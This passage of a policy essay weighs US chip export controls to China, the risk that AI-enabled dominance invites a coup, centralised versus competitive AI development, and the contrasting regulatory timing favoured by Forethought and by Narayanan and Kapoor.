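Chip controls make cooperation with China harder. Amodei wants to keep China behind and also wants the world to outlaw the worst uses of AI. Such a ban would restrain China only if its government accepted it, and that government has less reason to agree with countries that are trying to hold back its industry. The controls would also do little about cameras and databases, which run on ordinary equipment, or about a cheap model reading people's messages. American policy has wavered too, since the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but in December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved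 Chinese customers.

Chip controls also carry a risk if they succeed, because the better they preserve an American lead, the more the world depends on American safeguards against a coup. Forethought warns that rapid progress might let one country dominate all others, and that whoever staged a coup there could go on to control the rest of the world. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly has less reason to accept either risk, because a lead of a year or two would matter less.

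A single national AI project would be easier to guard against foreign spies than several companies, and might avoid a race in which firms cut corners. But it would also put the most capable systems under one chain of command. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to design any central project so that nobody can use it for a coup. Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust centralisation. They think restricting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure and concentrates power, and so could help cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

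Both sides would keep several companies in the market and require them to tell outsiders more about their systems. Neither would have much reason to oppose banning domestic mass surveillance or giving the legislature technical experts. This agreement is useful because the two sides expect such different futures. Competition alone would not satisfy Forethought, however, because if five companies all accept the same government's terms, that government is as free to act as it would be with only one company.

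The two answers still disagree mostly about when to act. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to correct policies as evidence accumulates. This works well for regulating data brokers and police cameras, because people can already see the harm and measure whether a rule reduces it. It works badly for automated armies, because a limit on how many armed machines one person can command would disrupt almost nothing while few such machines exist, but would be much harder to pass once generals, suppliers and a head of state had come to rely on them.
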